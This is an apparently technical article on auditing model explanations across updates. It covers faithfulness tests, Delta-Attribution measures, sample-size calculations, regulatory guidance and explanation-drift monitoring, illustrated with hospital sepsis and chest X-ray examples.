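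Reinforcement learning trains the reasoning even when a site has only labels. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a reward for a correct answer makes the whole text more probable. Doi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues and by James Chua and Owain Evans suggesting that models trained this way reason more faithfully than others, though still imperfectly. The reward reinforces reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached them.

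### Contradictions between explanations

A site can also compare a model's explanations with one another. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) studied a model that judged whether one sentence implied another by first writing an explanation, then deriving the label from that explanation alone. They generated statements that contradicted each explanation and trained a second model to work backwards from those statements to inputs that might lead the first model to write them.

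The model wrote for one input that snowboarding takes place outside, and for another that it doesn't. The search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. About 443 of them came from realistic inputs, or 4.5% of the test set. Reading explanations by hand turned up none, so a hospital that spot-checks a few dozen would probably miss such contradictions.

A contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues point out that a model may really recognise a dog in an image when asked one question and fail to recognise it when asked another. Both explanations would then be accurate, and the error would be in the model's decisions. Explanations from different versions can also contradict each other and both be correct, as the loan applicant's were.

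Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to remove such inconsistencies through training. If a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, it should also answer that penguins can fly, or else give a better reason for its answer about sparrows. They had GPT-4 write related questions and Claude 2 answer them in line with the first explanation, then trained Llama 2 13B on the results. They measured consistency as the share of related questions on which the model gave the answer that another language model expected from reading its explanation. Consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four training datasets, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

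Chen and colleagues treat consistency as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Their method can raise consistency by improving the explanation or by changing the model's other answers to fit it. In a hospital, the second route would mean changing predictions for some patients to match the explanation given for another patient, which is harmful if that explanation was too simple. When Llama 2 generated its own training examples for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

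### Whether the label and the reason share their evidence

A model can learn to give good labels and good reasons as two unrelated skills. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) raised this possibility for models trained on both and proposed two tests for it. The first adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the input and checks whether the labels and the reasons get worse at the same noise level. The second uses ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the words that matter most for the label, retrains the model, and checks whether this harms the reasons more than removing random words does. It then removes the words that matter most for the reasons and checks the labels in the same way.

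T5, a language model with 220 million weights, passed both tests on questions about everyday knowledge and on SNLI. On one set of questions, labels and reasons both held up at a noise variance of 15 and both collapsed at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their models had learned from human-written reasons throughout training, so the result may not hold after a site continues training on labels alone. A site with access to the weights could run the noise test on the model before and after the update. If the updated model's reasons stayed fluent and unchanged at a noise level that now disrupted its labels, the update probably weakened the link between them.

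A site can also force the label to depend on the reason by using two models, one that writes a reason and another that chooses the label from that reason alone. Fine-tuning only the second model on local labels would keep this dependence. But the reason often leaves out information needed to choose the label. Even when people wrote the reasons, T5's accuracy on two versions of the everyday-knowledge questions was 84.8% and 68.6% when it saw only the reason, compared with 90.4% and 80.8% when it also saw the question.

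## Checking an update before it is released

Different kinds of explanation can stop matching the classifier in different ways, but a site can check them all with much the same procedure. It runs the old and new versions of the classifier on the same records, compares their predictions and explanations, and tests the new explanations before any doctor or loan officer sees them. Most of this work doesn't require records with known outcomes.

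### The steps and what each one catches

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the old version | Nothing alone, but the comparisons depend on it | Faults the old version already had | No |
| 2. Freeze an audit set | Nothing alone, but it prevents a change of records from looking like a change of model | Kinds of patient that nobody thought to include | Only for measuring accuracy |
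| 3. Record which explainer and baseline belong to which version | Explainers, baselines and saved explanations left over from the old version | A current explainer that describes the model badly | No |
| 4. Compare predictions | Patients whose label or probability changed, such as B | Patients such as A, who have the same score for new reasons | Only for telling corrections from new errors |
| 5. Compare explanations | Shifts between inputs, including patient A's | Whether either explanation is correct | No |
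| 6. Test the new explanations for faithfulness | Mismatches, including stale explanations | Whether the model's reasons are good ones | Usually not, but checks of named concepts need concept labels |
| 7. Have people review changed cases | Reasons that make no sense locally | Shortcuts that look plausible | No, but it takes experts' time |

### Preparing the comparison

Keeping the old version means keeping everything that produced its output: the weights, the threshold, the code that prepares the inputs, the explainer, and the baseline or background records. If the vendor hosts the model, the site may not have these files, but it can still run the audit set through the old version before the update and save the predictions and explanations.

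The audit set should combine a random sample of local records, some records from the original site, and rare combinations of inputs. The random sample shows how the update affects results for typical patients. The original site's records show whether the update has made the model perform worse there. A hospital that can't obtain those records could ask the vendor to run both versions on them and return the results.

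A random sample will contain very few patients with rare combinations, such as B, who has a high laboratory value and a low marker. The hospital therefore needs to search for them, and it can use all its records, including those without outcomes. It should report the results for these patients separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the averages.

Freezing the audit set means that nobody uses it for training or for choosing the training settings. All of a patient's records should go into either the audit set or the training set, since two records from one patient can be nearly identical. After several updates, the site's choices will start to fit the audit set anyway, so the site should add new records to it with each update.

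The version record should list the exact files used to produce each prediction and each explanation. A tester can check the list by loading those files, recomputing the explanations for about 20 audit records, and comparing them with those on screen. The same check would have shown whether the unchanged maps beside T3A's predictions came from the network as it was before adaptation.

### Comparing predictions

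A tester can begin by counting the labels that changed in each direction and measuring how far the probabilities moved. Suppose the labels of 20 out of 200 patients change from negative to positive. The hospital then knows only that the new version will raise more alarms. If it also has the patients' outcomes, it might find that 14 of the changes are corrections and 6 are new errors.

If the update changed labels but no attributions, the tester should next confirm that it moved only the threshold or a constant in the score.

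### Delta-Attribution

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, developed a set of measures for comparing explanations, which they call Delta-Attribution. They start by subtracting the old attributions and the old score from the new ones:

Δφ(x) = φ_new(x) − φ_old(x)

Δf(x) = f_new(x) − f_old(x)

Both versions have to use the same baseline and score the same class. Hemmat and Fatemi use the class that the new version predicts. They compute each attribution by resetting one input to its baseline and recording how much the score falls. The main measures are:

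- Size of the change, Σ|Δφᵢ|.
- Rank overlap, the number of inputs in both versions' top ten divided by the number in either top ten.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much each input's share of the explanation changed. The tester drops the signs and scales each version's attributions to sum to 1, which gives shares p and q. If m is the average of p and q, the divergence is ½Σpᵢ·log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½Σqᵢ·log(qᵢ/mᵢ).
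- Conservation error, |ΣΔφᵢ − Δf|, the gap between the total change in the attributions and the change in the score.
- Coupling, the correlation across records between Σ|Δφᵢ| and |Δf|. It is high if the explanations changed most for the patients whose scores changed most.

The table gives these measures for the example patients, with scores for the positive class. Using the negative class for patient B would reverse the signs but leave the other measures the same. The divergence uses base-2 logarithms, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The table compares the top input instead of the top ten because there are only two inputs.

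| Measure | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Old attributions | (3.0, 0) | (3.0, 0) |
| New attributions | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −2.0) |
| Difference | (−1.5, +1.5) | (−1.5, −2.0) |
| Size of the change | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Change in score | 0 | −3.5 |
| Same top input? | Tied in the new version | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Conservation error | 0 | 0 |

The change is almost as large for patient A as for patient B, although A's score stayed the same. Rank overlap and the divergence ignore signs, so both would show no change if every attribution switched from positive to negative.

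The conservation error can be nonzero even when the attributions are correct. If the attributions satisfy additivity, the error equals the change in the baseline score. For example, if fine-tuning only adds 0.5 to every score, the attributions correctly stay the same, but the conservation error is 0.5. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend switching to an additive method such as integrated gradients when the error is high, but that would not remove the part caused by the baseline change. A site can remove it by subtracting the change in the baseline score from Δf. The corrected check would still miss patient A's old attributions, as the additivity test does.

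Measuring coupling requires many patients, and the result depends on who they are, so the same update can have quite different coupling at two hospitals. For the example update, coupling is 0.65 if the two inputs are independent and normally distributed, but about 0.02 if they have a correlation of 0.95. With correlated inputs, the explanations change just as much as with independent ones, but the scores hardly change.

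### What the 45 comparisons found

Hemmat and Fatemi tried the measures on five kinds of classifier and three standard datasets, with three pairs of versions for each combination, or 45 comparisons. The datasets contain measurements of breast tumours (569 records), chemical analyses of wine (178) and images of handwritten digits (1,797). The versions in each pair were trained on the same records but differed in a setting, such as the depth of the trees or the number of neighbours. None of the classifiers was a neural network, and the comparisons did not test fine-tuning.

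The table gives averages over nine comparisons for each kind of classifier. A nearest-neighbour model predicts by vote among the most similar training records. Gradient boosting adds decision trees one after another.

| Classifier | Size of the change | Conservation error | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 |
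| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

The highest coupling was 0.998, for a support vector machine that changed from a polynomial to a radial kernel (two ways of measuring how similar records are) on the tumour data. The largest divergence was 0.357, for gradient boosting with deeper trees on the same data. Hemmat and Fatemi do not state the base of their logarithm, so this divergence may not be on the same scale as those for patients A and B.

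The differences between kinds of classifier are probably exaggerated. Random forests and nearest neighbours show the largest changes, and they are the two kinds whose scores Hemmat and Fatemi had to compute as log-odds from probabilities. On that scale, a small change in the vote can look like a very large change in the explanation. When all five neighbours agree, the probability is 1 and the log-odds is about 20.7, given the small constant they add to avoid dividing by zero. If one neighbour in ten disagrees, the log-odds falls to 2.2.

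In five comparisons, the top ten inputs were identical and the conservation error was exactly zero, probably because the two versions were the same classifier each time. Three of the updates changed only how the software searches for neighbours, not which neighbours it finds. One switched a support vector machine between two settings that are equal on standardised data. The last switched a forest between two rules for how many inputs to consider at each split, both of which give three when there are 13 inputs. Hemmat and Fatemi present these as cosmetic updates that the measures correctly identified. The results are a useful check of the code, but they don't show that the measures can identify a small, harmless update.

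On the wine data, the same switch between equal settings produced a coupling of 0.956, among the highest in the study. Rounding errors may explain this. The coupling is a correlation, so it doesn't reflect the size of the changes, and a site should interpret it only if the explanations changed by a meaningful amount.

Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as benign if coupling is below 0.2, rank overlap is above 0.9, the conservation error is near zero and the change is in the smallest quarter. They would investigate an update with coupling below 0.2 and a medium or large change, or a divergence above 0.15. They describe these thresholds as engineering defaults that are not universal. A hospital with only one update cannot tell whether the change is in the smallest quarter, because it has no earlier updates to compare it with.

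The method takes little compute. Resetting each input once for 256 records with 30 inputs takes about 8,000 predictions per version. The method works well for finding patients and inputs that deserve attention, but the evidence doesn't yet support using its thresholds to approve an update.

### Patients whose prediction stayed the same

A site should report how much the explanations changed separately for patients whose predicted label changed and those whose label stayed the same. A large change in explanation is expected when the label also changes, but needs a closer look when the label stays the same.

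The average explanation change across all patients doesn't show whether the change is concentrated in patients whose labels changed. Suppose one update changes the labels of 20 patients out of 200, with an average explanation change of 3.0 for those 20 and 0.1 for the other 180. Another update changes no labels but has an explanation change of 0.39 for every patient. Both updates have an overall average of 0.39.

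Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, make a similar argument about altered images. They rotated, shifted, brightened or compressed photographs, or added noise to them, and compared a fixed model's explanations before and after. They kept only the pairs for which the predicted class stayed the same, because otherwise the comparison could not separate fragile explanations from changed decisions. The same reasoning applies to a site checking an update, although there the model changes and the record stays fixed.

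Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's figures are less useful than their argument. On average, the predicted class stayed the same after a 20-pixel shift in only 0.1% of cases, but many of the networks were unsuited to their task. For one dataset, they replaced the last layer and apparently did not train the new one. The reported rates also conflict. The highest rates reported for each of the five kinds of alteration average 41%, so no dataset could average more than that, yet they report an average of 63.3% for ImageNet.

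In the two-feature example with independent inputs, the update changes the label for a quarter of patients. The average size of the explanation change is 1.6 both for these patients and for the rest, so reporting only the changed labels would leave out most of the patients whose explanations changed.

Keeping the same label is a loose standard, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge. A patient whose probability rises from 0.51 to 0.95 keeps a positive label, but the prediction has changed a lot. A hospital could sort patients into three groups: those whose label changed, those whose label stayed the same but whose probability moved by more than 0.05, and those with nearly the same probability. Patient A belongs to the last group, where a large change in the explanation is hardest to notice in ordinary use.

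### Testing the new explanations and reviewing cases

The checks so far measure change. To find a mismatch between explanations and predictions, the site has to test the new explanations on the new version, using infidelity for attributions, expert labels for concept scores and the self-consistency test for written reasons.

Testing the old explanations on the new version as well is a useful control. For patient B, with one input reset at a time, the old explanation has an infidelity of 3.125 and the new one has an infidelity of zero. If the old and new explanations score about the same, either the model barely changed or the software is still explaining the old version. Comparing the two versions' predictions and weights should show which.

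The test must not repeat the calculation that produced the explanation. Hemmat and Fatemi measure each input's attribution by how far the score falls when that input is reset, so their attributions would automatically pass a test that resets one input at a time. Resetting two inputs together, or replacing values with those of real patients, gives a more independent test.

People should then review some cases whose label changed, some whose label stayed the same but whose explanation changed a lot, and a few random cases for comparison. Grouping the cases by the input that gained the most influence makes patterns easier to see. A doctor who reads 20 cases in which the care-pathway marker gained influence may recognise that staff set the marker only after they suspect sepsis. The reviewers should include someone who knows how the hospital records each input.

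Faithfulness testing comes before this review because reviewers can judge whether the model should use an input but not whether it does. If the predictions improve but the explanations fail the test, the hospital could release the new version and hide the explanations until it fixes them. If the hospital returns to the old version, it must also restore the old explainer and baseline.

### How many records are enough

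Suppose that a new explanation passes the faithfulness test for 80% of 200 audit records. The 95% interval for the true pass rate is roughly

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.80 ± 0.055

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving this interval takes four times as many records, and narrowing it to 2 points either side takes about 1,540 records.

Now suppose that the old version's explanations passed for 85%. If the hospital had tested the two versions on separate samples of 200, the estimated decline of 5 points would have an interval of 7.4 points either side, so there might be no decline at all. Testing both versions on the same records helps because only the records with different results matter. If b records passed before and fail now, and c records failed before and pass now, then

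change = (c − b)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 14 records newly fail and 4 newly pass, the pass rate changes by −10/200, or −5 points, with an interval of 4.1 points either side. The pass rate has probably fallen, though by anything from 1 to 9 points. Pairing helps much less when many records change result. With 30 new failures and 20 new passes, the decline is still 5 points, but the interval is 6.9 points either side.

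Detecting a smaller decline takes more records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, a hospital would need about 2,900 records per version if it tested the two versions on separate samples. In a paired comparison, where both versions are tested on the same records, about 780 records would be enough if 6% newly failed and 3% newly passed. Both figures assume one record per patient, because repeated records from the same patient add less information.

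Rare combinations need their own calculation. If the new explanations pass for all 60 patients who resemble B, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. In general, when n records produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Testing many inputs or subgroups also creates false alarms. If a hospital checks 30 inputs separately, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one or two false alarms even if nothing has changed. It can reserve strict tests for a few inputs chosen in advance and treat alarms on the others as leads for the reviewers.

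### Setting thresholds

A large change in explanations should trigger a review but not block an update, because the new explanations may be correct. A clear loss of faithfulness should block at least the explanations. For example, the hospital might require the 95% interval for the change in pass rate to exclude a drop of 5 points or more. The paired result with 14 new failures and 4 new passes would not meet this requirement, because its interval extends to a 9-point drop.

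To decide what counts as a large explanation change, a site needs to know how much explanations vary by chance. It can fine-tune the old version twice on the same local records with different random seeds, then compare the two results on the audit set. If the average change is 0.4 between the two runs and 1.6 between the old version and either run, the update changed the explanations much more than a different seed would. If both figures are about 0.4, the change is no larger than the variation between seeds.

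One pair of runs gives a rough estimate. Five runs give ten pairs, though the pairs are not independent. Some classifiers, such as logistic regression, usually give the same result whatever the seed, so the site can train them on random resamples of the local records instead of changing the seed. The site should also run the explainer twice on one version of the classifier, to separate the explainer's randomness from the training's.

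If the explanations vary widely between runs, the local records don't determine them. Among equally accurate runs, the site could choose the one whose explanations stay closest to the original model's, but only if the original model's reasons suit local patients.

Runs can agree on a change that the local records did not require. In the earlier example where x1 always equals x2, weight decay leads every run to (1, 1), although the old weights fit equally well. Retraining with a penalty on distance from the old weights would show that the change was unnecessary.

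Each explanation method also needs its own thresholds. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's experiments, GradCAM scored 0.72 for stability on ImageNet and integrated gradients scored 0.46, while the choice of network made less difference. A threshold based on GradCAM maps would probably flag most integrated gradients maps. The site should write down all its thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the new version passes.

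### What regulators ask for

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The current edition (August 2025) keeps these three parts. The recommendations are not binding.

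The 2024 text explicitly covers changes that differ between clinical sites. Under it, manufacturers should explain which local conditions justify those changes. One of its hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which the manufacturer retrains to suit patients at particular sites. The manufacturer needs no new application if it follows its plan, but it does need one if it has to use a different standard for the correct answer from the one in the plan.

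Many of the FDA's recommendations resemble the steps above: keeping test data out of training, setting acceptance criteria in advance, justifying the sample size, and having a way to return to an earlier version. The FDA also asks how the device will show users which version produced an output. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

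The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. This matters for explanations because small changes can add up. If ten updates each moved 0.1 of the weight from the laboratory value to the marker, each would look minor, but together they would change the weights from (2, 0) to (1, 1). A site should therefore keep the original version as well as the previous one.

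Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should check specifications that a change might affect, even if the change is not meant to alter them. The guidance contains no recommendation to test explanations, but a manufacturer that listed faithful explanations among the device's specifications would have a reason to test them after each update.

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A hospital or bank that makes the modification itself takes on the provider's duties. Local fine-tuning could therefore create both obligations if the provider's original assessment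 did not cover it.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Unlike the FDA guidance, the Act mentions explanations. The instructions for a high-risk system must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output, and the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret that output correctly. Someone refused a loan based on such a system's output can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision. The Act does not prescribe a test of whether that explanation describes the version the bank used.

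## Monitoring explanations after the update, and whether they warn of wrong predictions

When an updated model goes live, the outcomes of new patients aren't known yet, but the software can compute explanations for them immediately. A hospital could compare this month's explanations with earlier ones to check whether its patients or the model's behavior have changed. It could also inspect one patient's explanation for signs that the prediction is wrong. Explanations have proved fairly useful for detecting changes across many patients, but poor at identifying individual wrong predictions.

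### Detecting a shift across many patients

Explanation shift is a difference between one model version's explanations for two sets of records. It is not the same as explanation change, where the record stays fixed and the version differs. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, look for it with a second classifier:

1. Compute attributions for held-out records from the original population, and label them 0.
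2. Compute attributions for the new records with the same model, and label them 1.
3. Train the second classifier on half of these attributions to predict the label.
4. Measure its AUC on the other half.

An AUC near 0.5 means the two sets of explanations look alike. If the AUC is clearly higher, the second classifier's weights show which inputs' attributions have changed.

In one example, the model's score is x1 + x2. In the old records, x1 lies between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2. In the new records, the two ranges are swapped. The scores have the same distribution as before, so someone monitoring only predictions would notice no change. But the average attribution rises by 1 for x1 and falls by 1 for x2.

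This works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the software recomputed the baseline as the average of the new records, every attribution would lie between −0.5 and 0.5 again, and the shift would disappear. A site should therefore reset the baseline at each model update, but not between updates.

Monitoring explanations also avoids some false alarms. When Mougan and colleagues shifted an input that had no effect on the outcome, a test on the inputs detected the shift, but the predictions and explanations stayed the same. In another experiment, they changed only the correlation between two inputs, from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each input alone found no difference, but the SHAP values clearly differed. A test on both inputs together can also find this change, so the comparison slightly overstates the advantage of monitoring explanations.

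They also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data. The explanations shifted least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status accounted for most of the difference.

The method can't detect a change that affects only outcomes. An attribution depends only on the model and the record, so if both stay the same, the attribution does too. Suppose a hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier, and many patients who would have developed sepsis no longer do. Their records at the time of prediction look the same as before, so their scores and explanations don't change, but the model now raises more false alarms. Mougan and colleagues give this as the reason their method cannot predict a loss of performance.

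Labels make it possible to compare the explanations of models trained on different sets of outcomes. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) simulated two sets of outcomes, swapping the roles of two inputs between them, and trained a model on each. The distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions were indistinguishable between the two sets, but the SHAP values differed. A site that fine-tunes on recent labels makes the same kind of comparison when it checks the update before release.

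### Whether the warning comes in time

A shift in explanations is most useful as a warning if it comes before the predictions fail. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether it does on a fixed classifier of graphs (networks such as payments between accounts). The classifier outputs a set of possible labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. They measured how much warning an alarm based on explanations gave before that rate collapsed.

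They expected an early warning only if the model had two sources of evidence for the same label. For example, the earlier classifier raises an alarm if lactate is high or blood pressure is low. If most sepsis patients have both, and the hospital gradually stops measuring lactate, blood pressure will appear increasingly often in the explanations while most predictions stay correct. If the blood pressure readings later become unreliable too, the predictions will fail, but the explanations will have changed well before that.

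In simulations with 30 runs for each kind of change, their main measure warned a median of 8 to 13 steps ahead for three kinds of gradual change. For a fourth, the alarm came 14 steps too late. When they added a second measure, the combined monitor warned 8.5 steps ahead for that kind too. This is weaker evidence than the other results, because they designed the second measure after seeing the failure.

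The alarm's timing depended on whether the model could still classify accurately without the evidence that was about to disappear. Of 30 models trained in the same way, 18 could. When nodes gradually vanished from the graph, the alarm came a median of 29 steps before these models failed. For the other 12, it typically came after the failure.

The main measure also raised no alarm when Szandala and Raczkowski increased the number of background links in the graphs, even though the 90% guarantee collapsed in all 30 runs. Two detectors that compared the graphs themselves or the network's internal summaries of them raised an alarm in at least 97% of these runs.

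On real Bitcoin transactions, the main measure detected an artificial, gradual change 27 steps early, with no false alarms in 15 stable runs. But neither the explanations nor the rate of positive predictions gave any warning when a darknet market's closure abruptly changed what illicit transactions looked like. Nobody has yet shown an early warning of naturally occurring, gradual harm in data of this kind.

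### How deployment platforms compare attributions

Cloud platforms offer simpler monitors for tables of data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares the ranking of inputs in live data with their ranking in the training data. Let a be an input's overall attribution in the training data. The software lists the inputs in their live order and computes

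DCG = Σ a(input at live rank i) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (the same sum with the inputs in their training order)

In AWS's example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. The live order is the reverse, so

NDCG = (0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2) / (0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2) = 0.69

The service raises an alert when a score falls below 0.90. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* specifies that the service computes one score for each label from overall SHAP values, so an alert doesn't identify the inputs or patients responsible.

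Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes a monitor that uses the same score but lets users set the alarm level. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes one that instead tracks each input's attributions separately. Google Cloud's *ThresholdConfig* gives Jensen-Shannon divergence as the distance for numerical inputs. Attributions are always numerical, so the software probably uses the same distance for them.

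| Platform | What it compares | Reference | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Ranking of inputs (NDCG) | Training data | Below 0.90 |
| Microsoft | Ranking of inputs (NDCG) | Training data | Set by the user |
| Google Cloud | Distribution of each input's attributions | Training data or earlier live data | Distance above 0.3 by default |

The ranking score can miss large changes. It uses the live attributions only to put the inputs in order, so if the live attributions in the admissions example became 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, the score would still be a perfect 1. Even a reversed order may not trigger an alert. If two inputs with training attributions of 0.60 and 0.40 swap places, the score is 0.91.

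After fine-tuning, the site also has to recompute the reference with the new version, or it will mistake the update for a change in its patients. In the two-feature example with independent inputs, the average size of the old version's attributions is 1.6 for the laboratory value and 0 for the marker, while the new version's is 0.8 for each. The two features therefore tie in the live ranking, so chance decides their order, and the score against the old reference is either 1 or 0.63.

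The long-term availability of these services is also uncertain. AWS closed its monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers can keep using it. Microsoft labels its version a preview and does not recommend previews for production use.

### Using heatmaps to find individual errors

A doctor who sees a heatmap beside a prediction might expect to notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether software could use such heatmaps to flag wrong predictions. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on other NIH patients, patients from Stanford Hospital in California, and patients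 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

Each pairing of an X-ray with one of up to 12 findings counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network, about 86% of them from NIH. A flag was a network's prediction that a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the site and network, so there were many errors to detect.

They scored each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment:

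enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

For example, if the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, enrichment is 1.6. A map with heat spread evenly over the whole image scores 1. Before the analysis, they set out three hypotheses:

- Heatmaps for the same finding have lower enrichment at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags have lower enrichment than correct ones.
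- Adding enrichment to the model's confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

The old thresholds failed badly for some findings. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it found about one case out of 121, and the transformer found none. Both networks still ranked the patients fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76, so a new threshold would have found many of the missed cases.

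The results for the first hypothesis were mixed. The convolutional network's enrichment was lower for five of the six findings tested at Stanford and four of the ten in Hanoi. Its overall enrichment hardly changed at either site, because the mix of findings was different, so a monitor that pools all findings could miss these declines. The transformer's enrichment fell for some findings and rose for others.

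The next table covers the other two hypotheses. The first two columns of figures give the AUC for separating correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and its threshold. The last column gives the change in AUC from adding enrichment to a detector that already uses confidence and the agreement between predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. The researchers calibrated the detector on a separate half of the NIH test patients.

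| Network and site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

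Enrichment was close to chance at detecting wrong predictions in most cases, and always worse than confidence. Adding it to confidence raised the AUC by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. The same was true for findings that the networks had not flagged.

Adding enrichment made the detector worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At NIH, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned a small negative weight for enrichment. That weight had the wrong sign in Hanoi, where flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right. Enrichment computed from LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so the reversal wasn't specific to GradCAM.

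The mix of findings probably caused much of the reversal. In Hanoi, the convolutional network flagged infiltration (hazy shadowing in the lung) 195 times, but only 58 X-rays showed it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. Infiltration also had some of the least concentrated heatmaps, so low enrichment coincided with errors across all the flags, even if it couldn't separate correct infiltration flags from wrong ones. Within single findings, enrichment was close to chance at distinguishing correct flags from wrong ones at both sites.

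In a further analysis, Chapagai and colleagues recalibrated the detector with labels from each hospital. Enrichment still did not help identify wrong flags, but it did help identify missed findings. The AUC for missed findings rose by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated heatmaps than correct negatives, as one would expect if the network had detected real evidence but not enough to reach the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

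Enrichment is also a crude measure of whether a heatmap makes sense. All the findings are in the chest, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the correct lung. A radiologist might notice that mistake, but the study did not test how radiologists use the maps. The maps often missed the abnormality. For 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the outline drawn by radiologists 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a point chosen by other radiologists.

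### Why a class activation map repeats the score

For many convolutional networks, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat the heatmap as a second opinion. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps Aₖ, each with a value at every position u on a grid of N positions. In the DenseNet, there are 1,024 feature maps on a 10 by 10 grid. Average pooling reduces each map to its mean, and the last layer computes the score z for a class from these means:

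hₖ = (1/N)·Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

z = Σₖ wₖ·hₖ + b

Here the wₖ are the weights for that class and b is a constant. The class activation map applies the same weights at each position without averaging first:

M(u) = Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ(u)

The mean of this map is

(1/N)·Σᵤ M(u) = Σₖ wₖ·[(1/N)·Σᵤ Aₖ(u)] = Σₖ wₖ·hₖ = z − b

The mean therefore equals the class score minus a constant, b. Suppose a grid has four positions and b is −1. The maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a mean of 2, so both give a score of 1. When a doctor sees a lot of heat beside a confident prediction, the amount of heat adds no evidence beyond the score.

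The location of the heat still adds information, because many different maps have the same mean. Enrichment measures location, and for flags it was almost uncorrelated with confidence. It failed to detect errors because the evidence behind confident false positives was usually in the chest too.

The identity applies to the full map. For this kind of network, GradCAM shows the same map, up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero. If the full map is (6, 2, −4, 4), its mean is 2, but the displayed version's mean is 3. The identity also doesn't apply to the transformer in the study, which has no pooling layer of this kind. Even so, the transformer's heatmaps were no better at detecting errors.

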